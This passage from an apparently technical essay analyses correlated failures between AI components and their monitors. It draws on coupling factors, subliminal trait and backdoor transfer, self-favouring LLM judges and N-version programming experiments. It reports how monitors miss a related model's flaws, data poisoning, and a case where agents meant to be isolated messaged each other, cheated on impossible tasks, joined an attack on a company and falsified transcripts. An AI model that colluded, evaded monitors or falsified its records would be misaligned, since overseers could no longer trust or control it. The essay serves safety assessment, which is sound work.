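Now suppose that each method in the pedestrian example has its own hard 1% of inputs. A camera network might perform poorly in the dark and a lidar network in heavy spray. Each still fails half the time on its own hard inputs and one time in 10,000 on all others, so its overall failure probability is still 0.0051. But the probability that both fail on the same input is now only about one in a million. That is about 26 times lower than if their failures were independent, and about 2,500 times lower than for two detectors with the same weakness.

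Real methods are unlikely to divide the hard inputs so neatly, but using two methods can help even if some inputs are hard for both. If two elements built by method A are as likely to fail together, on average, as two built by method B, a mixed pair is on average no more likely to do so. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of θ_A(x)θ_B(x) is at most the square root of the product of the averages of θ_A(x)² and θ_B(x)².

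Littlewood extended the result to hardware, where operating conditions take the place of inputs. He worked through invented data for 20 demands on a system with two components of each type. The estimated probability that a pair fails was 9.1% for two components of type A, 7.6% for two of type B and 6.6% for one of each. The mixed pair was the least likely to fail, but multiplying the two types' failure rates, which assumes independence, would have given 2.9%, less than half the estimate for that pair.

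Littlewood and colleagues warn that if method B is much less reliable than A, a mixed pair may fail more often than two elements built by A, even though its failures are less correlated. They also warn that diversity can do harm in a majority vote. Suppose three road conditions each make up 1% of driving, and each of three networks handles a different one and fails in the other two. In each condition, the two failing networks outvote the third, so the system fails 3% of the time. Three copies of any one network would fail only 2% of the time. For two-out-of-three systems, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing the best mix that did not depend on conditions nobody can verify in practice.

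If an assessor could claim that two elements fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, the product of their failure probabilities would be a cautious estimate of the probability that both fail. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify such a claim for a real system. The model is a good reason to choose different methods for the two elements, but it doesn't show how much a particular pair's failures overlap.

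The same equation applies to an AI system and the monitor that checks it. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) uses it for a model that writes code and another that looks for flaws in it. One difficulty function gives the chance that the first model introduces a flaw, and the other gives the chance that the second model misses it. Ghanem argues that the covariance will be positive for related models, because a model that treats a flawed pattern as normal will tend both to produce it and to leave it unflagged. This is plausible, but the strength of the effect has to be measured for each pair of models. Ghanem proposes measuring it with a coincident-failure ratio, which is the observed joint failure rate divided by the rate expected if the failures were independent. For the two detectors with the same weakness, that ratio is 96.

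### Three safeguards and one common cause

Layered defences usually have more than two elements. Suppose a model's refusal training, a monitor and a human reviewer each fail to stop 10% of harmful actions. If they fail independently, all three fail on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of them.

Now suppose that 2% of harmful actions share a feature that defeats all three safeguards, such as looking like routine maintenance. Each safeguard still fails 10% of the time overall, so it must fail on about 8.2% of the other actions. The probability that all three fail is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³, or just over 2%. This is about 20 times the 0.1% expected if the failures were independent, and nearly all of it comes from the shared feature.

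A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would lower the figure only from 2.05% to 2.00%. Perfecting the three safeguards against every other kind of harmful action would also leave it at 2%. Halving the frequency of the common cause would almost halve it. In this example, money is far better spent on finding out what the safeguards have in common than on adding another layer.

Anyone who relies on three safeguards has to count how often all three fail together, because checking them two at a time does not show this. Three safeguards that each fail on 10% of harmful actions could have φ = 0 for every pair and still all fail together on 1% of those actions, ten times the rate predicted by independence. This happens if every harmful action that defeats two of them also defeats the third. Eckhardt and Lee criticised an earlier model for calculating the probability of larger joint failures from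 the probabilities for pairs.

### What φ hides

How much a correlation φ between two components' failures raises the probability of joint failure depends on p, the probability that each component fails. With p = 0.0001, φ = 0.01 makes joint failure about a hundred times as likely as it would be if the failures were independent. With p = 0.1, the same φ makes it only 9% more likely.

φ can equal 1 only if two elements fail equally often, and when their failure rates differ, it can be low even in the worst case. Suppose a planner chooses a dangerous path on 0.1% of inputs and a monitor would miss a dangerous path on 10% of inputs. If the planner's failures all fall within the monitor's 10%, the monitor catches none of them. But φ is only about 0.09, because the planner makes no mistake on most of the inputs where the monitor would miss one.

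φ also depends on which inputs the elements meet. Take the two detectors with the same weakness and change only how often the hard inputs occur.

| Share of hard inputs | One detector fails | Both fail | Multiple of the independent prediction | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 0.000001% | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.025% | 695 | 0.42 |
| 1% | 0.51% | 0.25% | 96 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 10 | 0.47 |
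| 100% | 50% | 25% | 1 | 0 |

φ is a poor summary of how often the detectors fail together. It is 0 both when no inputs are hard and when all of them are, because the detectors fail independently in each case, but joint failures occur once in 100 million inputs in the first case and once in four in the second. As the share of hard inputs rises from 0.1% to 10%, φ hardly changes while joint failures become a hundred times as frequent. The ratio of the joint failure rate to the rate predicted by assuming independence is also a poor summary, since it falls over the same range.

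A φ measured on daytime motorway images is therefore a poor guide to how the same detectors fail together in a city at night. Eckhardt and Lee similarly doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe how programs fail together, because the probability of a joint failure varies from input to input. A reported φ is useful only alongside each element's failure rate, the rate of joint failure and a description of the inputs used to measure them. Even then, an agent that seeks out inputs on which every safeguard fails can make joint failure far more frequent than these figures suggest.

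## Tracing the causes that AI components share

The calculations so far started from a given overlap between two components' failures. Dependent failure analysis is the search for the causes of that overlap, ideally before the system is built.

According to *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), which deals with digital control systems in nuclear power plants, a common-cause failure requires both a failure cause and a coupling factor. The failure cause is the condition that makes a component fail, and the coupling factor lets that cause reach several components. In the earlier example of two pedestrian detectors trained on one mislabelled dataset, the wrong labels are the failure cause and the dataset is the coupling factor. A list of everything two components share therefore identifies only possible coupling factors, and the analysis also has to cover what could go wrong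 with each shared item.

Analysts often treat similar components as one group for simplicity, which can hide differences in what they share. The nuclear study instead gives each group with a common coupling factor its own β. Suppose a planner and its monitor share a base model, while the monitor and a backup planner share a dataset. The monitor then belongs to two groups. A single β for all three components would hide that the two planners share neither the model nor the dataset.

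### Coupling factors and their AI counterparts

ISO provides a framework for identifying dependent failures in Annex C of Part 9. The annex offers only guidance, and the free preview of the standard omits it. The seven classes below use safety engineers' common names for them, so anyone citing them in a safety case should check the wording against the full text.

| Coupling factor | Example in conventional electronics | AI counterpart |
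|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | Two controllers use one power supply | Two components call the same hosted model or run on the same processor |
| Shared information input | Two controllers read one speed sensor | Two detectors read one camera, or a monitor sees only the model's own account of its actions |
| Insufficient environmental immunity | Heat upsets both chips | Snow, or an input crafted by an attacker, confuses both networks |
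| Systematic coupling | One wrong requirement leads to the same bug in both programs | Both networks have the same training data, training objective or written specification |
| Components of identical type | Both channels use the same chip | Both components are copies or fine-tuned versions of one base model |
| Communication | One controller sends another an invalid speed | A planner's explanation persuades the monitor that a dangerous path is safe |
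| Unintended interface | One program overwrites another's memory | Separate agents find a way to exchange messages |

According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Dependent Failure Analysis for Safety Critical IP and SoCs*, the clock signal is a typical shared resource in hardware, and a systematic error can affect both processor cores in a redundant pair.

For AI components, environmental immunity must also cover the content of the inputs. Ghanem cites research in which inputs crafted to fool one model also fooled others, to the extent that the models shared structure. Two networks that pass every heat and vibration test could still both fail on the same altered road sign.

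Systematic coupling and identical type are the hardest classes to assess for AI. They cover training data, base model, training objective and written specification, each of which needs separate treatment.

### Training data

Models trained on the same data can make the same mistakes. As an example, Ghanem describes a study of about 331,000 C programs written by nine language models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable to attack, and the models differed only slightly and made broadly the same coding errors. Ghanem attributes these errors to insecure code in the public sources that all such models train on.

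The study shows only that the models have similar tendencies, not how often two of them fail on the same task. Shared data is a plausible explanation for the similarity, but the models may have other things in common. To isolate the effect of data, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different datasets and compare their failures.

An attacker can also affect several components by tampering with data they share. Ghanem reviews research in which a handful of crafted training files steered a code-writing model towards insecure suggestions. Other researchers found that tampering with web-scale datasets is practical at modest cost. If a code-writing model and its monitor both learn from the tampered data, the model may produce insecure code that the monitor has learned to treat as normal. Ghanem argues for this joint effect but cites no direct measurement of it.

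An assessor rarely gets to inspect a base model's training data. Chip designers face a similar problem with circuits they buy, and Semiconductor Engineering explains that the supplier's dependent failure analysis should list possible shared causes for the integrator. A carmaker that buys a base model would need the same analysis from its supplier, including where the data came from and which other products use it.

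### Base model

Two components fine-tuned from one base model can both keep its errors. Related models can also come to share traits through subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to that trait.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model, the "teacher", to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences to remove any reference to the trait, then fine-tuned another copy of the model, the "student", on what remained. The student developed a preference for owls too.

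Blank and colleagues found that the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activations in a particular direction, and that a student trained to reproduce the numbers learns nearly the same shift. That direction also represents owls in a copy of the same model, but other models represent concepts differently. When the researchers shifted the activations of the model OLMo along its own direction for a trait, it became worse at predicting numbers that another model, Qwen, had produced under the same trait.

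A student model can pick up more from its teacher than a preference for an animal. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained on a more capable teacher's answers to ordinary instructions improved at counting letters by about 17 percentage points. A student with a different base model did not improve (9.5%, against 9.3% for its control), although direct training raised its score to 80.9%. Backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger, can also pass between related models. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studies which training methods let misaligned behaviour pass through benign data.

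The main question for a dependent failure analysis is whether subliminal learning requires a shared base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* by varying what the teacher and student had in common. They counted the runs in which the student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did.

| What teacher and student shared | Runs above every control | Median rise in preference in those runs |
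|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Initial weights, but not the order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Neither initial weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Not even the architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits can therefore pass between unrelated models, but in this test the effect was much stronger within one model. Tang and colleagues worked mostly with small models and animal preferences. Some of the strongest transfer between different models came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability. The percentages don't indicate how often a monitor would inherit a dangerous trait.

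The effect also appears fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one setting, a student model named wolves in 50% of its answers under the prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no prompt, close to its original 9%. However, Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation.

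An engineer should therefore ask whether either component learned from the other's outputs, or both from the outputs of a third model. Such training is common because a model's outputs are a cheap source of examples. Filtering those examples for unwanted content doesn't rule out a shared fault, since the experimenters had filtered theirs too.

### Model judges and their relatives

Developers often use one language model to judge the outputs of another. If the judge favours outputs from related models, it may also overlook their flaws.

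*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four families of openly available models. Judges from each family made 9,312 judgements in total, comparing pairs of answers from different families in both orders. No judge scored its own output. Each family's answers received more support from their own family's judge than from the other judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The more obvious measure of favouritism, how much more often a judge picks its own family than the others, made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi not at all, but mainly because Qwen wrote better answers.

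Familiarity seems to be part of the reason. Tokens in a related model's answer were, on average, about twice as predictable to a judge as tokens in an unrelated model's answer. Adjusting for this reduced the family effect by 61%. The result fits the idea that a model treats what it would have written as normal, though Awuni and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation.

The effect is stronger when judges score their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, each of eight judges ranked its own answer higher than the rest of the panel did, by 1.22 places on average. Some of this apparent favouritism may be ordinary error, since a judge that cannot answer a hard question may not recognise a wrong answer either. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore recommends comparing how often a judge picks its own wrong answer with how often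 it picks a wrong answer from another model of similar ability.

Preferring one answer to another is also different from missing a hazard. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) provides more relevant evidence from tests of ten models as monitors of code and computer use. The monitors saw the same action either in a fresh conversation or as something they had done earlier in the current one. They tended to rate the action as safer when it was presented as their own. In one setting, this made them five times as likely to approve code written under the influence of a planted malicious instruction.

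In a coding test, a model rated a correct patch above a faulty one 99% of the time when it judged its own work in a fresh conversation, but only 89% of the time when it gave the rating in the same response as the patch. Telling the monitor that it had written the code had little effect by itself. The bias toward its own work was strongest when the model had just produced the action, and weak or absent when another model or a person had produced it. A developer who tests a monitor only on a fixed set of other models' actions can therefore overestimate how well it will work.

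### Training objective

Separate data and separate base models don't help if both components learn to satisfy the same flawed measure. There is less evidence for this than for the effect of shared base models, because related models usually also share their objective, and few experiments test the two separately.

Tang and colleagues provide one of them. In on-policy distillation, a student model generates text, and a teacher model gives the probabilities it would have assigned to each next token. The student is trained to match those probabilities. The teacher's preference for an animal also passed to students with different initial weights and pretraining data, and students that shared the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage. In tests with more models, the preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

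Much of the signal was fairly overt, since removing animal names from the objective sharply reduced the transfer in a variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens. But the student's training text contained no mention of the animal, so a check of the text alone would have found nothing. Two monitors from different suppliers could pick up the same bias if both learned from the same teacher or from the same reward model's scores.

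Judges show a related effect. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared each judge's scores with reference judgements of quality and found that the data used to train a judge after pretraining influences how much it favours its own answers. An assessor should therefore ask who or what scored each component's outputs during training, and by which rules.

### Written specification

Developers give a document that defines what counts as dangerous to a planner and its monitor, or to the people who label their data. An omission in that document affects both components, even if they share nothing else. Suppose it defines a pedestrian as a person standing or walking. The planner then drives towards someone who has fallen in the road, and the monitor approves the path. Tests written from the same document will not reveal the problem.

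Ghanem cites a 2026 experiment in which coding agents wrote 48 versions of one program. Many of the failures the versions shared occurred where the specification was hard or ambiguous. A conventional, hand-written monitor would not solve this problem, because it also checks against the written requirement. Ghanem concludes that only the person or organisation responsible for the requirement can decide whether it is right.

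### Ghanem's six dimensions and the coincident-failure ratio

In a paper on AI systems that build, defend and test software, Ghanem identifies six dimensions of what two such systems may share and suggests a test for each.

| Dimension | What two components may share | Suggested test |
|---|---|---|
| Data provenance | Pretraining or fine-tuning data | Disclosure of the overlap; harmless markers planted in public sources |
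| Model lineage | Base weights, a common teacher or an architecture family | Coincident-failure ratio; agreement on mistakes |
| Training procedure and vendor | Reinforcement and safety-training data, evaluation suites | Ratio across vendors; judging with authorship hidden |
| Toolchain and context | Agent software, system prompts, retrieval sources | Audit of the configuration; harmless test instructions |
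| Verification method | Reliance on learned judgement, as opposed to fixed rules or mathematical proof | Ratio for each class of fault; a list of the faults that fixed rules cover |
| Basis of the check | The model's expectation, the written specification or the real need | Review of the specification by its owner; test cases based on the real need |

This is more specific than a rule that the components must come from different vendors. According to Ghanem, changing vendors addresses the training procedure and part of the lineage, but the data usually still overlaps. The table has no row for messages between components or for physical causes such as heat, so it supplements the standard's coupling factors and cannot replace them. Ghanem ran no experiments and calls it an untested hypothesis that systems which build, defend and test fail together.

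Engineers can measure the coincident-failure ratio for any model and monitor by dividing the monitor's miss rate on the model's flawed outputs by its miss rate on flawed cases from elsewhere. A monitor that misses 30% of the model's flaws and 10% of other flaws has a ratio of 3. If 2% of the model's outputs are flawed, 0.6% of all its outputs are flawed and get past the monitor, compared with 0.2% if the two failed independently. Ghanem writes the ratio as ρ, which is different from the failure correlation φ.

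A ratio of 1 indicates independence if the two sets are equally difficult. They can easily differ, because a good model may leave only subtle flaws that are hard for any monitor to detect. Engineers can check by running a monitor with a different base model on both sets. If that monitor misses 20% of the model's flaws and 10% of the others, difficulty accounts for a ratio of 2, which leaves a factor of 1.5 for what the siblings share. Awuni and colleagues made a similar correction when they compared different judges on the same answers.

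Small samples give a very rough ratio. With 100 flaws in each set, a measured ratio of 3 is compatible with true values from about 1.5 to 6. Ghanem recommends measuring a separate ratio for each class of fault, because a monitor may be independent for one class but not for another. Ghanem also recommends measuring again whenever either model changes.

### Agents that were meant to be isolated

Unlike conventional electronics, an AI agent may look for ways around a barrier. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents based on several models. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal service that all the agents could use and that was not designed to keep users apart.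 About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

This combined a common cause with a cascade. Many of the agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks, which led them separately to look for ways to cheat. Once they found the shared service, one agent's discovery could change what hundreds of others did. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point taken on work that stemmed from a single coordinating agent. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents together achieved things they could not have achieved alone.

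An analysis that treated the agents as separate runs would have missed all of this. The architecture would have included the shared service as a source of software but shown no communication path between agents. For AI agents, engineers need to list every service, file store and log through which one component could influence another, whatever its intended purpose.

The case also bears on monitors, because a monitor that relies on an agent's transcript depends on that agent for its information. METR found falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though all were on a small scale. The figures are approximate, since three investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable. But the basic finding that separate environments did not isolate the agents from one another does not depend on precise counts.

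### A model and its monitor, row by row

In an invented example, a carmaker fine-tunes one base model twice. The first version, the planner, turns camera images into a path for the car and gives a short written reason. The second, the monitor, checks each path and can trigger a simple program that stops the car. The requirement that the car not follow a path into a pedestrian is rated ASIL D. The engineers want to split it into one ASIL B(D) requirement for the planner and one for the monitor.

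The analysis covers performance shortcomings as well as malfunctions, as Sari and Reuss propose. Below, "closed" means a countermeasure or test result blocks the path to a joint failure. "Open" means there is not enough evidence, and "failed" means the engineers have found a joint failure that violates the requirement.

| Coupling factor | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | The processors and power supplies are separate. Both receive software from one update server, but each rejects a corrupt file. | Closed |
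| Shared information input | Both use the same front camera, so dirt on the lens can hide a pedestrian from both. | Failed |
| Environmental immunity, hardware | Both processors pass the tests for heat, vibration and electrical interference. | Closed |
| Environmental immunity, inputs | Neither fine-tuning dataset includes heavy snow, and nobody has tested the pair in it. | Open |
| Systematic coupling, training data | Both inherit the same pretraining data, which the supplier does not disclose. Tampering or missing groups of pedestrians could affect both. | Open |
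| Systematic coupling, learned outputs | Many of the monitor's training examples are paths written by the planner. Filtering them does not rule out inherited traits. | Open |
| Systematic coupling, training objective | The same labelling guide determined the planner's reward and the monitor's labels. Nobody has checked the labels against a second guide. | Open |
| Systematic coupling, specification | The definition of a pedestrian leaves out people lying in the road. | Failed |
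| Identical type | Both come from one base model, and the measured coincident-failure ratio is 3. | Failed |
| Communication | The planner's written reason could mislead the monitor. The engineers now pass on only the path, and reject it if it is malformed. | Closed |
| Unintended interface | Both can read and write the same diagnostic log, and nobody has tested whether an entry by one can affect the other. | Open |

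Two of the failed rows are fairly simple to fix: the engineers can give the monitor its own camera, then correct the definition and retrain both components. The shared base model is harder to fix. In simulation, the engineers collected 400 dangerous paths from the planner and 400 from an unrelated planner. The monitor approved 120 of the planner's paths and 40 of the unrelated planner's. A monitor with a different base model approved 48 and 40, so the planner's paths were only slightly harder to judge, and most of the 80 extra approvals must come from what the planner and its own monitor share.

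The monitor still stops 70% of the planner's dangerous paths, which may well justify installing it. But it lets through three times as many as the engineers would expect if its failures were independent. This evidence does not support the split, so both components inherit ASIL D. Neither correcting the camera and the definition nor closing the five open rows would change that. The open rows also count against the claim for now, because the burden of proof is on the engineers to show that the two elements are sufficiently independent.

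## Testing whether redundant programs fail together

Listing what two components share can identify ways they could fail together, but measuring how often they do requires a test. Researchers have run the most thorough tests on ordinary computer programs, where it is usually clear whether an output is right. Such tests have recently become much cheaper because coding agents (systems in which a language model writes, runs and corrects code) can produce dozens of versions of a program.

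### N-version programming

The tests grew out of N-version programming, which takes the majority output of separately written programs. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) dates the technique to 1978. With two versions there is no majority when they disagree, but the disagreement still shows that one of them is wrong.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe two early uses of redundant programs. The Airbus A310 runs two programs for its slats and flaps and disconnects the system if their outputs differ by too much. A railway control system around Gothenburg turns the signals red when its two programs disagree.

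Algirdas Avizienis, one of the technique's inventors, also hoped it would save money. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, quote his suggestion that companies might build highly reliable systems from versions that nobody had formally verified or validated. ASIL decomposition similarly trades rigour for redundancy.

### How the test works

Researchers run N programs on the same T inputs, compare each output with the correct answer and record every failure. If program 1 fails on a fraction p₁ of the inputs, program 2 on a fraction p₂ and so on, and they fail independently, then for any one input

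P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N) is the probability that no program fails,

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p_N/(1 − p_N)] is the probability that exactly one fails, and

P_more = 1 − P₀ − P₁ is the probability that two or more fail.

Independence therefore predicts about T × P_more coincident failures, meaning inputs on which at least two programs fail. If the researchers observe K of them, they calculate

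z = (K − T × P_more) / √(T × P_more × (1 − P_more))

The denominator is the standard deviation of K, so z measures the gap between the count and the prediction relative to chance variation. If the programs fail independently, z exceeds 2.33 in about one in 100 experiments.

Suppose three programs each fail on 1,000 of a million inputs. If their failures were independent, we would expect at least two programs to fail together on about three inputs. If the researchers find 20 such inputs, z is about 9.8, which is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

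A large z shows that the failures are dependent, but it is a poor measure of how strong the dependence is, because running the same programs on four times as many inputs would roughly double z. The ratio of observed to predicted coincident failures is a better measure.

The test also needs a source of correct answers, because comparing the programs only with one another would miss the errors they all share.

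### The 1986 experiment

Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write a version of the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. It checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and produced 241 true-or-false results. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every version.

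The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results differed from those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. They estimated that a million such unusual radar events would correspond to about 20 years of operation.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed. But Knight and Leveson found 1,255 inputs on which at least two programs failed, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. The Shape of Code calculates from their data that about 127 coincident failures would be expected if the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson rejected independence, with a z-statistic of 100.51.

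The students' separation did not prevent their programs from failing together. One Virginia program failed on 71 inputs, and two Californian programs also failed on all 71. A vote among these three would not have caught any of those failures.

Some programs shared a mistake in reasoning. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by calculating the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, because the rest of the code differed, but the first program failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry rather than the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug.

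### The dispute over the result

Avizienis and three of his former students, Kelly, Lyu and Joseph, objected that the experiment had not tested N-version programming properly. They argued that the programming process was too casual, the problem too small and the 200 acceptance tests too few, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own study at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which six programs had contained 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

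Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults does not measure how often programs fail together. Many joint failures in their experiment came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs. They also found no sign that the Los Angeles study had tested for independence. Their own programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, which was lower than any failure rate the critics had published.

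A NASA experiment provided a stronger reply to the critics. Researchers including Kelly tested 20 programs written at four universities with a process closely related to the one in Los Angeles, and they also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* reports the results. The critics may still be right that a better process reduces shared failures, but they had no evidence that it makes failures independent.

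The objection about the size of the problem is more serious. The programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, and Knight and Leveson wrote that their result might not extend to other applications. They recommended against relying on N-version programming in crucial systems until there was more evidence, but did not conclude that it is useless.

### The same experiment with coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using the original specification. They combined five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust) to produce 69 programs. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on the million inputs.

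Of the 48 accepted programs, 27 never failed. The other 21 often failed together. The researchers counted 429 coincident failures, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently (z = 29.2). The excess was much larger within each language. The 13 Pascal programs had 419 coincident failures, compared with 2.7 expected.

The difference arises because one very unreliable program failed 10,469 times. In the full set of 48, its failures had many opportunities to coincide with another program's by chance, which raised the prediction. The ratio for the whole set, 3.7, therefore understates the dependence.

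Most of the joint failures came from one geometric error. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but the smallest circle that contains them can be much smaller. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 contains them. If the limit is 8, a program with this error wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

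Ron and colleagues attribute much of the overlap to weaknesses in the specification. This explanation is convincing for two other conditions, where the specification leaves open which of two angles to compare, but less so for the circle error, because that requirement is clear and the agents got the geometry wrong.

Using different agent systems or programming languages did not reliably prevent the error. When both programs in a pair had failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs (φ = 1) in 87 of 158 pairs from different agent systems and 81 of 146 pairs written in different languages. But no program from OpenAI's Codex, one of the agent systems, failed, so the error was avoidable.

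The result comes from a single specification and one program per combination of agent, model and language. The launch interceptor problem has also been in the research literature for decades, and the models may have been trained on some of the same material about it.

### What voting achieved

Voting helped even though failures were correlated. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took a majority vote in each. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a group failed on 131. Of the single programs, 56% never failed, compared with 68% of the groups.

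A simple model reproduces the 131 almost exactly. It assumes that 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs and that no other failures coincide. A group of three then fails on those inputs if at least two of its members are among the 18.

- Groups with exactly two of the 18: 153 pairs × 30 other programs = 4,590
- Groups with three of the 18: 816
- Total: 5,406 of 17,296 groups, or about 31%

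These groups each fail 419 times and the rest never fail, so the average is 5,406 × 419 / 17,296 = 130.96, compared with the published 130.99. If two of the remaining programs also share ten failing inputs of their own, the model reproduces the published average, the 429 coincident failures and the 11,844 groups that never failed.

In this model, voting removes a failure when only one member of a group has it, but not when two members share it. A group containing two programs with the circle error therefore does no better on those 419 inputs than either of the two would alone.

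Much of the improvement also depends on the one very unreliable program, which accounts for more than half of the average of 387 failures per program. Without it, single programs fail 173 times on average. In the same model, voting among the remaining 47 would lower this only to 123.

Both experiments also show how far the programs in the voting groups were from failing independently. The last row below is calculated from the individual failure rates, and the 1986 voting average comes from a later analysis of Knight and Leveson's data.

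| Per million inputs | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Same, if failures were independent | about 127 | about 115 |
| Average failures, one program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures, majority of three | 37 | 131 |
| Same, if failures were independent | about 1.1 | about 0.3 |

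Voting cut the average failure rate by a factor of 19 for the students' programs but only about 3 for the agents'. An engineer who multiplied failure rates would have underestimated the average for the agents' groups by a factor of more than 400.

### More problems, more models

A single specification may make a particular mistake unusually likely. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) therefore used 224 programming-contest problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They left out problems that were too easy or too hard to reveal differences between programs. Twelve language models wrote solutions in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt, and the researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests.

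For each pair of programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. For example, if two programs each fail 5 of 10 tests, the number of shared failures expected by chance is 2.5. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, 72% did.

This comparison treats every test as equally hard, so some of the excess comes from hard tests that many programs fail. That part still counts in a safety claim, because redundant elements will also meet hard inputs in use.

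To measure how much of the possible benefit voting achieved, Nogueira and colleagues then divided the gain in reliability from voting by the gain expected if failures were independent. They counted a program as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test. Single programs were reliable 88% of the time and groups of five 91%. If failures had been independent, the groups would have reached roughly 95%, so voting achieved a little under half of the possible gain.

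| How the programs in a group were chosen | Share of possible gain, three programs | Share of possible gain, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In at least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Groups drawn from one model gained the least, as would be expected if a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. Changing the prompt made little difference. Combining different models helped most, but the gain depended on the pair. Groups built from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three programs and 0.69 with five, whereas five-program groups from one pair of weaker models did worse than the average single program.

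No group of models beat the best single model. When GPT-OSS worked alone, 98% of its solutions passed every test, compared with 97% for the best mixed pairing. A team that can identify the best model in advance may therefore lose reliability by having weaker models vote alongside it.

The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs and found that programs could fail differently for the same reason. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. Programs can therefore have a low φ on a small test set and still share a weakness that other inputs would expose.

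The study did not include the largest models, and several of those it tested are now old. Stronger models' errors overlapped less with those of other models, so the 0.44 figure may not apply to current systems. Contest problems are also short and precisely specified. Nogueira and colleagues argue that this makes independence easier to achieve than in larger software, where requirements are often ambiguous.

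### Is redundancy worthwhile without independence?

Les Hatton argued in 1997 that it is better to build three programs of ordinary quality and have them vote than to spend all the money on one program, as *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) explains. If voting makes failures 19 times rarer, as it did on average in the 1986 data, the single program would have to become 19 times more reliable to match it. Hatton doubted that software engineers could achieve this. He also expected the advantage of voting to grow as the individual programs improved.

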